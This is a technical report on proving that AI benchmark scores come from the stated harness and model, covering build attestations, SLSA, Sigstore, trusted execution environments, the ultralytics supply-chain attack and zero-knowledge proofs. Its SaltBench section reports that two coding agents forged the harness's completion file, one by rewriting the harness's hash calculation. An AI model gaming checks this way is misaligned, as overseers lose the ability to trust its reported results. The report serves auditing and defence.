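The check does not establish that the document is true. The invented developer could build the grader's image from a private branch and validly sign a statement that it came from commit `9f3c2ab`. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that build logs, signed checksums and ordinary build records prove only that some system made a statement. The value of a signature therefore depends on whether the signer was in a position to know the facts and whether the signer had a reason to lie.

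An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a computation. An attestation signed by the developer is little more than a promise, although the signature makes it easier to show later who lied. One from a build service is usually stronger evidence, because the service fetches the source itself and gains nothing from a high benchmark score.

### The fields of a build record

Two open standards define what such a record contains. In-toto is a general format for statements about software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that recommends, but does not require, its own format for describing builds.

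An in-toto statement identifies an artifact by its digest (the subject), records a claim about it (the predicate), and specifies how software should interpret that claim (the predicate type). Code reviews and test results can use the same outer structure, so one artifact can have several statements. In a SLSA build record, one part of the predicate describes the build requested from the platform and another describes how the build ran.

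An invented record for the grader's image in the example harness might contain the following. A real record would use JSON, full digests, and web addresses for the types and the builder.

```
subject
  name:          harness-grader
  digest:        sha256 4be1...
predicateType:   SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  buildDefinition
    buildType:   container image from a recipe
    externalParameters
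      repository:  example-lab/harness
      ref:         main
    internalParameters
      machine:     linux-x64
    resolvedDependencies
      example-lab/harness   commit 9f3c2ab
      grading-lib 2.4.1     sha256 c07d...
  runDetails
    builder:       hosted-builder
    metadata
      invocationId:  build-318
      startedOn:     2026-09-14 10:02 UTC
      finishedOn:    2026-09-14 10:07 UTC
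```

The external parameters are what the person who started the build requested. Arko and Asad warn that a verifier must check them, because an attacker can influence them. The platform sets the internal parameters. The resolved dependencies are what the platform fetched. Here the request named the branch `main`, which changes whenever someone adds a commit, and the platform found commit `9f3c2ab` there. The builder field identifies everything the reader must trust to run the build faithfully and describe it accurately.

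### Checking the example record

A reader who has the image and the signed record can check them in five steps:

1. Verify the signature and confirm that the key belongs to `hosted-builder`. A valid signature from an unknown key is worthless.
2. Compute the image's digest and compare it with the subject. If the developer supplies an altered image with the record of a clean one, the digests will differ.
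3. Check the repository and build type. Anyone could copy the repository, change the timeout rule and get a genuine record from the same builder for the altered copy.
4. Compare the commit with the one the developer named. An image built from a private branch would have a different commit in its record.
5. Compare the dependencies with the lock file at that commit.

These steps would catch most of the ways the altered timeout rule could have got into the image. An uncommitted edit on an engineer's laptop would not reach the builder, which downloads the source from the repository. If the engineer built the image on the laptop instead, the developer would have no record from `hosted-builder` to show.

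The steps cannot reveal a fault in the builder. An older version of SLSA's format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". If an intruder changes a file on the build machine, the builder may still write the correct commit into the record and sign it.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA grades builds by how hard their records would be to forge. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Build* defines four levels.

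| Level | Requirement | What forging the record takes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | There may be no record to forge |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Almost nothing |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

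Even an L1 record can catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that is missing from the public repository. L2 mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired for evading the controls. A platform may also reach L2 by reproducing an existing build and signing the record.

The SLSA build level describes only how a program was built, so an L3 harness can still have a bad timeout rule in its source. SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate track for how changes get into a repository. SLSA is also drafting a Build Environment track, which would check the build machine's software against known good values and require hardware that can attest to the machine's state. That track would let readers check some of what they now must trust the builder for.

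### Sigstore and transparency logs

Private signing keys are hard to look after. A thief who copies one can sign malicious releases until somebody notices and revokes it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this problem with "keyless" signing, which does use keys, but only briefly.

The signer's software creates a new key pair and proves the signer's identity through an existing account. For an automated release, this identity can be a particular workflow in a GitHub repository. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and expires within minutes. The software signs the artifact and deletes the private key. Sigstore records the certificate, the signature and the artifact's digest in a public log, so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

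That log is a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove or alter one undetected. It usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the digests of four entries, H is the digest function and ‖ means joining two values, then

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) ).

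To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The reader combines them with c and checks that the result equals the root. The number of digests needed grows slowly with the size of the log, and 20 are enough for a million entries. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) also describes a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

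A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different readers. Independent witnesses guard against this by comparing the roots they receive. The log also lets developers look for signatures they did not make. But the log can contain false statements, and an inclusion proof shows only that somebody added a statement to it.

### The hijacked ultralytics releases

In December 2024, attackers put malicious code into four releases of ultralytics, an AI library that had almost 60 million downloads. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the code in the earliest release downloaded XMRig, a program for mining cryptocurrency. Two of the four releases had valid attestations.

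Ultralytics published its packages from an automated workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. It used PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives a workflow short-lived permission to upload a package, so it does not need a permanent password. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 to 4 and 5 December. Version 8.3.41 stayed online for about 12 hours.

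For these versions, investigators had PyPI's attestations and the entries in Sigstore's log. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that both pointed to the project's real workflow and ruled out an upload with a stolen password. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build, but the records did not show which. Investigators later traced it to the GitHub Actions cache, which stores files that workflows reuse to save time.

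A user who checked the attestations of version 8.3.41 would therefore have accepted it. A valid attestation was as likely with a poisoned cache as with a clean one, so it gave no evidence about which one the build had used. Socket, a security company, reports that an engineer at Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, cited their validity as evidence that PyPI itself had not failed and blamed poor security practices in the project's own workflow. Both points are correct, since the attestations accurately identified the workflow that had published the malicious packages.

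The attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly on 7 December with an API token, a long-lived upload password that the project had not revoked. PyPI says the token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. This was a clear warning, but installation tools did not yet check whether a package had the attestations it should have.

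A stronger build platform could have stopped the cache attack. L3 requires that builds cannot influence one another even within the same project, and a shared cache lets one build affect another. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches in their release builds. Rebuilding version 8.3.41 without the poisoned cache, or comparing the package's files with the repository, would probably have exposed the added code. Harness developers could have protected themselves with a lock file made before 4 December, which would have kept them on an older release.

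### Trusted execution environments

Even a well-designed build service requires trust in the company that runs it and in everyone with access to its machines. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added code to its updates. They left the source repository unchanged, so investigators found the added code only by examining the build machines. By then, many companies and government bodies had received the updates.

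A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. AMD and Intel's current versions, SEV-SNP and TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a shared computer, can normally read and change their memory. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives and detects changes made by outside software. The operator can still pause the virtual machine or refuse to start it.

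Protection from outside interference is of little use to a reader who does not know what is inside. The hardware therefore computes a launch measurement, a digest of everything that the virtual machine loads as it starts. It begins with a fixed value and updates it for each component:

new measurement = H( old measurement ‖ H(component) ).

The components typically include the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the disk image. Changing a single byte of the kernel changes the measurement at that step and at every later one. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the measurement. Arko and Asad note that the measurement must also cover the kernel's start-up options, because otherwise the host could switch off a security feature without affecting the measurement.

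Remote attestation proves this measurement to someone elsewhere. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the firmware version and a small field that software inside the TEE can fill in, then signs the report with a key that no ordinary program can read. Certificates from the manufacturer link that key to a genuine processor.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for the recipient of the report. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match a value the recipient already trusts, and the report must contain a nonce, a fresh random number the recipient supplied. The nonce stops the operator from resending an old report.

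If the attestation report passes, a genuine processor started the expected software, but that software may still be badly written. Bicakci makes the same point about AI systems that score grant proposals, where attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used but not whether the decision was good. The measurement also covers only startup, so it stays the same if a trusted image later runs a malicious script.

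### Attestable builds

That last limit is a serious problem for builds, because a build runs whatever scripts the developer has put in the repository. Hugenroth and colleagues solve it by using a TEE and a sandbox together. The TEE protects their recording program from the machine's operator, and the sandbox protects it from the build. They call the result an attestable build, and it works as follows:

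1. The host starts a new TEE from a public image.
2. A small recording program inside the TEE, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and passes their commit hash to the Enclave Client. The client accepts only one such value, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The project's build runs in the sandbox, which afterwards passes on the artifact's digest.
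5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the image's measurement, the commit hash and the artifact's digest together. The signed document goes into a transparency log, and the host destroys the TEE.

Without step 3, the invented developer could use a build script on the private branch to replace the recorded commit with `9f3c2ab` before the hardware signed anything. The artifact's digest does not need this protection, because a false digest would not match the file that the reader downloads.

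Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE whose trusted hardware is outside the main processor. Their eleven targets included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that were still not reproducible. They compared builds in an ordinary sandbox outside the TEE with builds inside the TEE, which used either the same sandbox or a hardened one that intercepts every request to the operating system.

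| Build | Outside the TEE | In the TEE, ordinary sandbox | In the TEE, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All eleven targets | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |

Starting the TEE added another 42 seconds per build on average. NeoVim may have built faster inside the TEE, which keeps all its files in memory, for that reason. These delays would hardly matter for a harness, which someone builds once before an evaluation that may run for hours. Projects typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their workflow file, which is far less work than making a difficult package reproducible.

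Hugenroth and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. With all the verification steps in place, Tamarin found no way for an attacker to alter the source, the image or the artifact undetected. They assumed that the TEE is sound, so this check did not test the hardware.

An attestable build can still include a bad file from outside, because the design lets builds download dependencies and its guarantees about them depend on a lock file or copies stored in the repository. A build that restored an unpinned cache, as the ultralytics workflow did, could produce a malicious package with a genuine hardware signature.

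### Kettle and the expected measurement

Confidential.ai develops Kettle, an open-source build system for AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Arko and Asad, who describe the system, work for the company, so their claims about Kettle's advantages need outside confirmation. Kettle produces a full SLSA record, whereas the Cambridge prototype's signed document contains only the measurement and the two hashes.

Before a build, Kettle computes digests of the source, the lock file, every dependency and the build tools. It arranges them in a Merkle tree whose root identifies all the inputs. After the build, it writes a record with these inputs and the digest of each output. It then puts a digest of the record into the field of the hardware report that software can fill in:

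report data = SHA-256(record) ‖ nonce.

The field holds 64 bytes, 32 for the digest and 32 for the nonce. The processor signs the whole report, so its signature also covers the record. If someone later replaces the commit in the record, the record's digest will no longer match the one in the report. The build machine holds no separate signing key that a thief could copy.

A reader first checks the hardware report and its measurement, then compares the record's digest with the report data, and finally compares the artifact's digest with the record. The reader does all of this on their own computer, without a rebuild.

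The reader still has to know which measurement to expect. If the value comes from Confidential.ai's website, the reader is trusting the company's statement about its own software. Kettle's developers therefore make the virtual machine's image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from public source, compute its launch measurement and add it to a list of accepted values. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend the same approach for the first image in their system.

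Attested builds thus still depend on a byte-for-byte rebuild, but only of one image for each release of the build system. For the hypothetical harness with forty dependencies and two container images, a single rebuilt Kettle image could support separate records for all 43 parts, if the people who built them had used Kettle. Readers who do not want to rebuild the image can rely on someone else's signed list, but they then have to judge, again, whether that person is independent of the developer.

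Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one but say that the cryptographic chain holds without it. Hugenroth and colleagues consider a sandbox necessary, and their argument is stronger for harnesses, because whoever has a reason to cheat may also write the build script. A script that gained full control of the virtual machine could in principle change the record before Kettle submitted its digest. The hardware would then sign a false record, and the launch measurement would still be on every reader's list of accepted measurements.

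### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken TEE protections. Many attacks extract secrets, which matters little for a public harness because the build needs to be correct, not confidential. Others alter what happens inside the TEE. Hugenroth and colleagues discuss recent examples against AMD's and Intel's products, and cite a 2025 paper on memory aliasing, in which two memory addresses lead to the same stored data. AMD published a security bulletin about memory aliasing in 2024.

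Chip manufacturers generally respond to such findings with firmware updates, which Hugenroth and colleagues describe as prompt. Because the hardware report includes the firmware version, a reader can reject any build made on a version with a known flaw. Hugenroth and colleagues know of no successful attack on Nitro Enclaves, but suggest that this may be because researchers have less access to the hardware.

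Updates offer less protection against someone who can open the machine. Kettle's threat model excludes operators who put devices between the processor and its memory, induce faults or take the chip apart. Arko and Asad acknowledge that such attacks can break the TEE's guarantees.

This exclusion is reasonable for a small company that rents a cloud server, because its employees cannot touch the hardware. It is harder to accept for an AI developer that builds its harness in its own data centre, because the party under suspicion then has physical access to the machine. A reader could reasonably ask the developer to use a machine that someone else hosts.

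An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can forge any report from that processor. Hugenroth and colleagues propose revoking the affected artifacts and rebuilding them on newer hardware. That works for software that people are still installing, but it is not enough for a published benchmark score. Unless the build is reproducible, the new artifact will have a different digest from the one that produced the score, so its attestation does not apply to the old one. A log entry made before the theft would still have some value, because the key could not yet have been used to forge it, but it might be difficult to establish when the theft took place.

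### Rebuilding or trusting the hardware

A strong argument for reproducible builds is that checking one requires no trust in a processor manufacturer, cloud company or signing key. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the build on a machine of their own choice. But the developer has to make the build deterministic and keep it that way as its tools change. Hugenroth and colleagues note that Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The protection also depends on somebody doing the rebuilding, and few independent groups do.

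Supporters of attested builds reply that most software will never be reproducible, while an attestation works even if the build writes the current time into every file. It can also cover source code that the developer keeps private. Kettle can prove to a buyer that a secret grader came from a particular commit, though the buyer still couldn't read the grader's timeout rule. It can also prove that one dependency was among the inputs without listing the others.

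Rebuilding becomes harder over time as dependencies and source code disappear, which Nanni and colleagues found with old Android apps. A signed record can still be checked after that if the reader has the artifact and the manufacturer's certificates, but it loses its value if the hardware turns out to have been insecure.

The disagreement is largely about which failure is more likely. Someone who expects manufacturers to fix flaws quickly and developers to neglect determinism will prefer attestation. Someone who worries about a government that can compel a manufacturer, or about a developer that owns its machines, has good reason to insist on a rebuild. A harness's own package is usually small and written in Python, so rebuilding it is easy enough that the developer has little excuse for relying on hardware alone. Attestation is more useful for the container images and compiled dependencies,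 which rarely match when someone rebuilds them.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose combining attestation with reproducible builds by running the same build in TEEs from several manufacturers and comparing the artifacts. If all the artifacts match, the reader needs only one of the manufacturers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which. A corrupt compiler shared by all the builds would still go undetected, as it would with ordinary rebuilders. The method also cannot help with packages that can't be built deterministically, where attestation is most attractive.

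## Tying a score to the build that produced it

A matching rebuild or an attested build record can show where an artifact came from, but not that anyone ran it. Showing that it was run takes a run record, and a sceptical reader also needs some assurance that the developer did not write that record afterwards to fit the score.

### What harnesses record

Inspect writes a log each time it evaluates a task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log contains the model's name, the time, the generation settings, the overall results, and the input, output, target answer and score for every question. One command turns a log back into a settings file, so someone else can repeat the run with the same configuration. The log also has fields for the Git commit of the evaluation code and for package versions. The lm-evaluation-harness package similarly writes a commit identifier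 and a description of the software environment into its results, and it saves individual prompts and answers if the user asks for them.

A commit identifier in a log is weaker evidence than the digest of an artifact. If an engineer edits the harness's timeout rule without committing the change, Git still reports the same commit identifier, so a log could list that identifier beside a score from the edited code.

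By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. Users can turn on full logging, which takes more storage but can reveal faults that don't show in the settings. For example, the missing seeds that Singh and Srinivasa found were visible only in saved requests.

*Log Files* describes no way to sign a log, and Inspect's own tools can rewrite a finished one. Inspect has a function that keeps a history of corrections, but a person can bypass it by loading the log, changing any value and saving the file again. Even when someone uses the function, the "author" of a change is whatever name they type.

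One field can be checked against records outside the developer's control. Inspect saves the identifiers that OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers assign to each request, except in batch mode. If an independent evaluator ran the benchmark, the provider could look up those requests and confirm that it received them. The identifiers are much weaker evidence when a company evaluates its own model on its own servers.

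### SaltBench's missing build records

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) has unusually careful records but still has a gap in tying a score to the build that produced it. The benchmark compares coding agents given ordinary instructions with agents that must also write a formal specification and verify their code against it. A checker outside the agent's own tools, such as a hidden test suite, determines whether the code works.

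For the benchmark's early experiments, a public file lists digests of the tools, prompts, instruction files, checkers and the driver, which is the program that starts each run. Another file lists the digests of container images. The driver stops if the task files or the checker don't match their pinned digests. It also saves the digests it checked, the model name in every response and a digest of the transcript. A reader can use these records to trace a result to the exact checker.

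The main experiment, on five software components, has no such chain. Each run, or "cell", has a directory that records its task and instructions, and a file that records its cost. Hickey selected the agent client, Claude Code, by the full path to one installed version, because the usual shortcut would have followed the newest release. But the cells have no build-provenance record of their own, and Hickey calls the link between a cell and the tools behind it "a reconstruction after the fact and not a receipt".

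In *SaltBench*, Hickey writes that this experiment and an earlier stage shared the client "byte for byte", but the claim is based on a comparison of file sizes, and files of the same size can have different contents.

Comparing file sizes will usually catch an accidental mix-up between two releases of a large client, because their sizes usually differ. It gives almost no protection against a small edit or a deliberate substitution. Changing a 0 to a 1 in the line that controls timeouts, or a version number from 2.1.251 to 2.1.252, leaves the file the same length, and padding in a compiled program can absorb other small changes. Anyone substituting a file can also pad it to a chosen length. Computing a SHA-256 digest takes about a second and would have shown whether the files were identical, provided that the earlier stage had recorded a digest too.

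The gap probably doesn't affect Hickey's main finding, that the agents with the extra instructions cost more on all five components (one-sided p = 0.03). Both groups in that comparison used the client at the same path. The gap matters more for comparing the two stages or repeating the experiment with identical tools.

Three of the cells had run under an earlier version of the harness. Hickey calculated the result with and without them, and the extra instructions cost more on all five components either way. Other researchers could do the same when they doubt the origin of a few runs, but this works only if the other runs have good records.

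A run record must also be inaccessible to the model under test. In one set of SaltBench runs, which Hickey later discarded because of another fault, the harness decided whether an agent had finished by reading a file in the agent's own working directory. Two agents forged that file, one of them by writing its own version of the harness's hash calculation. The forgeries changed no scores, because the grader copies only the agent's solution into a clean project and builds it with separate tools.

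### Committing to a build before the run

A developer can rule out some kinds of cheating by publishing digests before the evaluation starts. The developer lists the digests of the harness's artifacts, the tasks and the settings, computes one digest of the whole list, and enters it in a transparency log. After the run, the developer publishes the list, and anyone can check that it gives the digest in the log. If the tasks must stay secret, the developer can commit to

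c = H( r ‖ tasks ),

where r is a long random number. Without r, someone could guess the tasks and test each guess against the published digest.

Hickey uses a version of this method, committing the instructions, checker, predictions and stopping rules to Git before the first run and recording later changes as dated amendments. But Git takes the commit date from the author's computer, so an outsider needs an independent timestamp to verify that the commit existed by that date.

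A commitment prevents the developer from trying several graders and choosing one after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show which grader ran. The developer in the example could commit to the clean image and then run the altered one. The commitment wouldn't reveal the mismatch, though it would make the mismatch harder to explain as a misunderstanding if someone discovered it later.

### Hash-linked measurement records

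The link from saved outputs to a published number needs a different kind of record. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, designed one for measurements of graphics processors, and the structure would also suit a benchmark. It has four kinds of entry:

- An observation is the record of one measurement, identified by its SHA-256 digest.
- A reduction is a calculation. It contains the name of a function, the digests of its inputs and the result.
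- A claim is a number as it appears in the publication, together with the digest of the entry that supports it.
- The root lists the digests of all the claims.

For the invented benchmark, the 500 task results would be observations. A reduction that counts timeouts as failures would give 310/500, and the claim would be 62.0%. An auditor recomputes every digest, checks that every linked entry is present, and repeats every calculation. If the developer claimed 64.6%, the auditor would find that the stated calculation gives a different number. The developer could instead declare a calculation that leaves out timeouts, but then any reader could see that they were excluded.

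The audit needs only the archive and takes time proportional to the archive's size. Alpay and Başaran prove that altering an entry causes the audit to fail, unless the person altering it finds two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The proof assumes that the reader already has the right root. Someone who alters an observation can recompute all the digests above it and produce a consistent archive with a new root, so the developer should publish the root as soon as the run ends.

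The record also cannot show that an observation is true. If the developer invents 13 successful task results before creating the archive, the archive will still pass the audit.

### Signed results

If the developer signs the results, readers still have to trust the developer. Bicakci's design for AI-assisted grant evaluation therefore keeps the signing key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

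The TEE computes a digest of the full model input (the instructions, scoring rules and grant application), runs the model, and computes a digest of the output. It puts both digests into a packet with the output, the launch measurement, the attestation and a timestamp from an outside authority. It then signs the packet with a single-session key certified by the attestation report. A harness could do the same with benchmark tasks in place of grant applications. A reader who rebuilt the public image could then compare its measurement with the one in the packet.

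Signing an evaluation's outputs does not verify the score computed from them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a leaderboard that can accept attested inputs and outputs but does not verify how the developer scored them. The leaderboard can therefore accept any kind of evaluation, including ones in which a model acts in a simulated environment, but the invented developer could also submit 500 genuine outputs with an unverified score of 64.6%.

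### Re-scoring the saved outputs

Someone with the saved outputs can check the scoring without querying the model. In the invented case, the checker would take these steps:

1. Rebuild the grader from commit `9f3c2ab`.
2. Download the 500 saved outputs, check their digests, and confirm that no tasks are missing.
3. Run the rebuilt grader on them.
4. Calculate the total by the rule in the public code.

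The grader passes 310 tasks, fails 170 and counts 20 timeouts as failures, which gives 62.0%. If the public build had produced the reported 64.6%, it would have passed 323 of the same outputs. With a deterministic grader, this difference rules out the developer's claim. Comparing fresh runs instead would have taken about eleven runs on each side.

Re-scoring usually takes little time or compute. Hickey ran the hidden test suites on 43 SaltBench cells in 246 seconds without using any model tokens. The checker should run the rebuilt grader directly rather than use Inspect's re-scoring command, which runs code specified in the log. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this is a security risk. With a log from the altered build, the command could also run the altered grader instead of the rebuilt one.

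A small difference after re-scoring does not prove that the developer used another build. Hickey first reported that one agent's code did not build, but the unchanged code later passed all 24 tests, and the reason is unknown. At the rate that Ding and colleagues found with rebuilt images (0.83%), about four of 500 verdicts would change, which is probably too few to explain a net difference of 13. The checker can also look at which tasks differ. Here the 20 missing failures are all timeouts, which points directly to the rule.

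Running the rebuilt grader on the saved outputs tests the grader and the total, but not the prompt or the tool loop. If an altered harness had given the model twice the stated time limit, the rebuilt grader would still confirm the inflated score. The developer could also replace failed outputs with successful ones. Producing a program that passes its tests is harder than making up a score, but the developer could copy a reference solution or use a stronger model. When a language model does the grading, its verdicts may vary between runs, so a mismatch is weaker evidence.

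### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For an evaluation, the statement might be that a model whose weights have a certain digest produced these answers, and that a certain grader scored them at 62.0%. The developer could keep the weights secret, and the reader would not have to trust any hardware manufacturer.

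Research so far concentrates on proving the model's calculations, which are by far the largest part of the work. *ZKTorch* (2025) showed that one system could handle every model in a standard industry test suite for small devices. Language models still take a lot of computation to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text. For Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, and *DiFR* (2025) collected further figures from other work.

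| Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens of context | 104 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens of context | 526 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B, with zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B, with zkLLM | One pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit |
| Llama 2 7B, with ZKTorch | One token | 2,646 seconds |

The figures come from different machines, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. At 388 seconds per question, proving a 500-question multiple-choice test with one inference per question would take about 54 hours, which is slow but possible. An agent benchmark could take far longer, because a single task can involve millions of tokens. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13B model, plus 23 days for the commitments. This estimate counts every token as a separate pass. A language model can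 process a finished text in one pass, so a well-designed proof might take much less time.

Methods that use less compute check only part of the calculation. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the model. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof is larger (3.4 MB compared with 183 kB). The reader could still miss an error outside the part they check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of a model's layers. Its tests went up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but included only one run at that size, so they give little evidence of how much the compute required varies.

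The provider must not know in advance which part the reader will check. Alpay and Başaran show that in their own test of matrix multiplication, which uses random numbers to detect errors, an attacker who knew those numbers beforehand could make the product wrong by half its size and still pass. Deriving the numbers from the claimed product prevented this.

None of these timings include an agent's shell commands, the sandbox or the test suite. Anyone can re-score public outputs, so their grading doesn't need a cryptographic proof.

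### Attestable Audits, step by step

Hardware attestation can cover the whole path from a harness to a result at a much lower cost. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. It works as follows:

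1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code (in effect, the harness) and the dataset.
2. If the model is too large, the provider can have a TEE compress it. The TEE signs a statement that links the digests of the original and compressed versions.
3. A fresh TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key.
4. The provider and the auditor each check this attestation. The provider then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the code and data, so that only this TEE can read them.
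5. The TEE computes digests of everything it received and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox.
6. The TEE signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, code and dataset to a single result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
7. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its weights have the audited digest. It signs each reply together with the prompt and the audit result.

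The altered timeout rule would change the digest of the audit code in step 6. A regulator who had the agreed code could detect this by comparing two short strings.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, and repeated the runs on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

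| | In the enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave did not cause the 7.5-point gap between its score and the GPU's. The two runs on ordinary processors scored about the same as the enclave run, and with 500 questions, differences of a few points could be chance. The GPU run used 16-bit precision and a different context size. The attested score is therefore for the compressed model, which differs slightly from the model a provider would normally offer.

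Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their price table gives about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the $2.61 price for the ordinary processor, so it omits the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again. They expect that GPUs with built-in TEE support could cut the overhead to about five times, but their prototype did not test this, and large models need several GPUs.

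In this experiment too, leaving out the answers that the program could not parse would raise the MMLU score from 51.4% to 57.4%. The attestation identifies the code that decides how to score those answers, but the public cannot read secret audit code and has to rely on the regulator. Because the TEE releases only one overall result, outsiders cannot re-score the answers. Everyone must also trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on TEEs from several vendors would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights or the questions.

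*Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which both parties verify the hardware attestation before the weights and private prompts enter the enclave. The evaluator writes the test code beforehand against a mock version of the model. The arrangement is meant to keep the questions from the provider, which, according to the paper, would see them in an ordinary evaluation through its servers. The alternative is for providers to hand over their weights, but the paper reports no known case of a leading model's developer doing so to protect a benchmark.

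### Unreported runs

If a developer publishes only the best of several runs, every digest and signature for that run can still be valid. *TRUST* (2026) lists a related threat to leaderboards, in which companies privately test several versions of a model and submit only those that score well.

Registering runs in advance lets readers see when a result is missing. In one comparison, Hickey registered 276 cells and accounted for all of them, including 12 that never ran and 3 that stalled. When a fault in the sandbox spoiled part of an earlier experiment, he discarded the runs from both groups, even those that had scored perfectly. Discarding only the failures would have raised the scores.

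But a developer can also run a public benchmark in private without registering anything, and no signature on the published run will reveal it. To limit attempts, someone else has to control something every attempt requires. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench, which controls the test itself. Each model takes a private test exactly once, after which the test becomes public. The Attestable Audits protocol could also limit attempts, since the auditor has to load the secret dataset into a fresh TEE for each audit and can count the attempts.

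Allowing only one attempt prevents honest developers from repeating runs to reduce the effect of chance. Requiring them to announce a fixed number of runs beforehand and publish every result lets them average their results but prevents them from reporting only the best ones.

### Which model answered?

Even a complete record of the harness usually identifies a hosted model only by name. An encrypted web connection assures the evaluator that a reply came from the provider's server, but the model name in the reply is only the provider's claim. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes lying about the identity of a deployed model among the threats that regulators should consider.

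The model name on a score can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In Hickey's runs with Claude Opus 5, the client passed some of the work to subagents that used Claude Sonnet 5, so a score labelled "Claude Opus 5" was partly Sonnet's work. In the group with ordinary instructions, Sonnet typically accounted for 16% to 37% of the tokens, depending on the task. Hickey also once counted ten sets of runs under the wrong model for a day, because the results table had no column for the model. Later tables took the name from each run's record.

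*DiFR* divides methods for checking a provider's inference into three groups. Cryptographic proofs, such as the zero-knowledge systems above, give the strongest guarantee but require the most computation. Activation-based methods compare numbers from inside the model with those from a trusted copy. Sampling-based methods check whether the claimed model would have chosen the tokens the provider returned. The last two need someone who holds the weights, and they must tolerate rounding differences between honest servers.

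For an open model, an evaluator can also compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy, without the provider's help. Suppose a prompt gets a certain answer 60% of the time from the real model and 40% of the time from a cheaper substitute. By the formula used earlier for comparing two success rates, about 94 queries to the provider and 94 to the trusted copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. The check covers only the period when the evaluator sends the queries, and a provider who recognised them could answer with the real model. The answers may also differ for a harmless reason, such as a difference in numerical precision.

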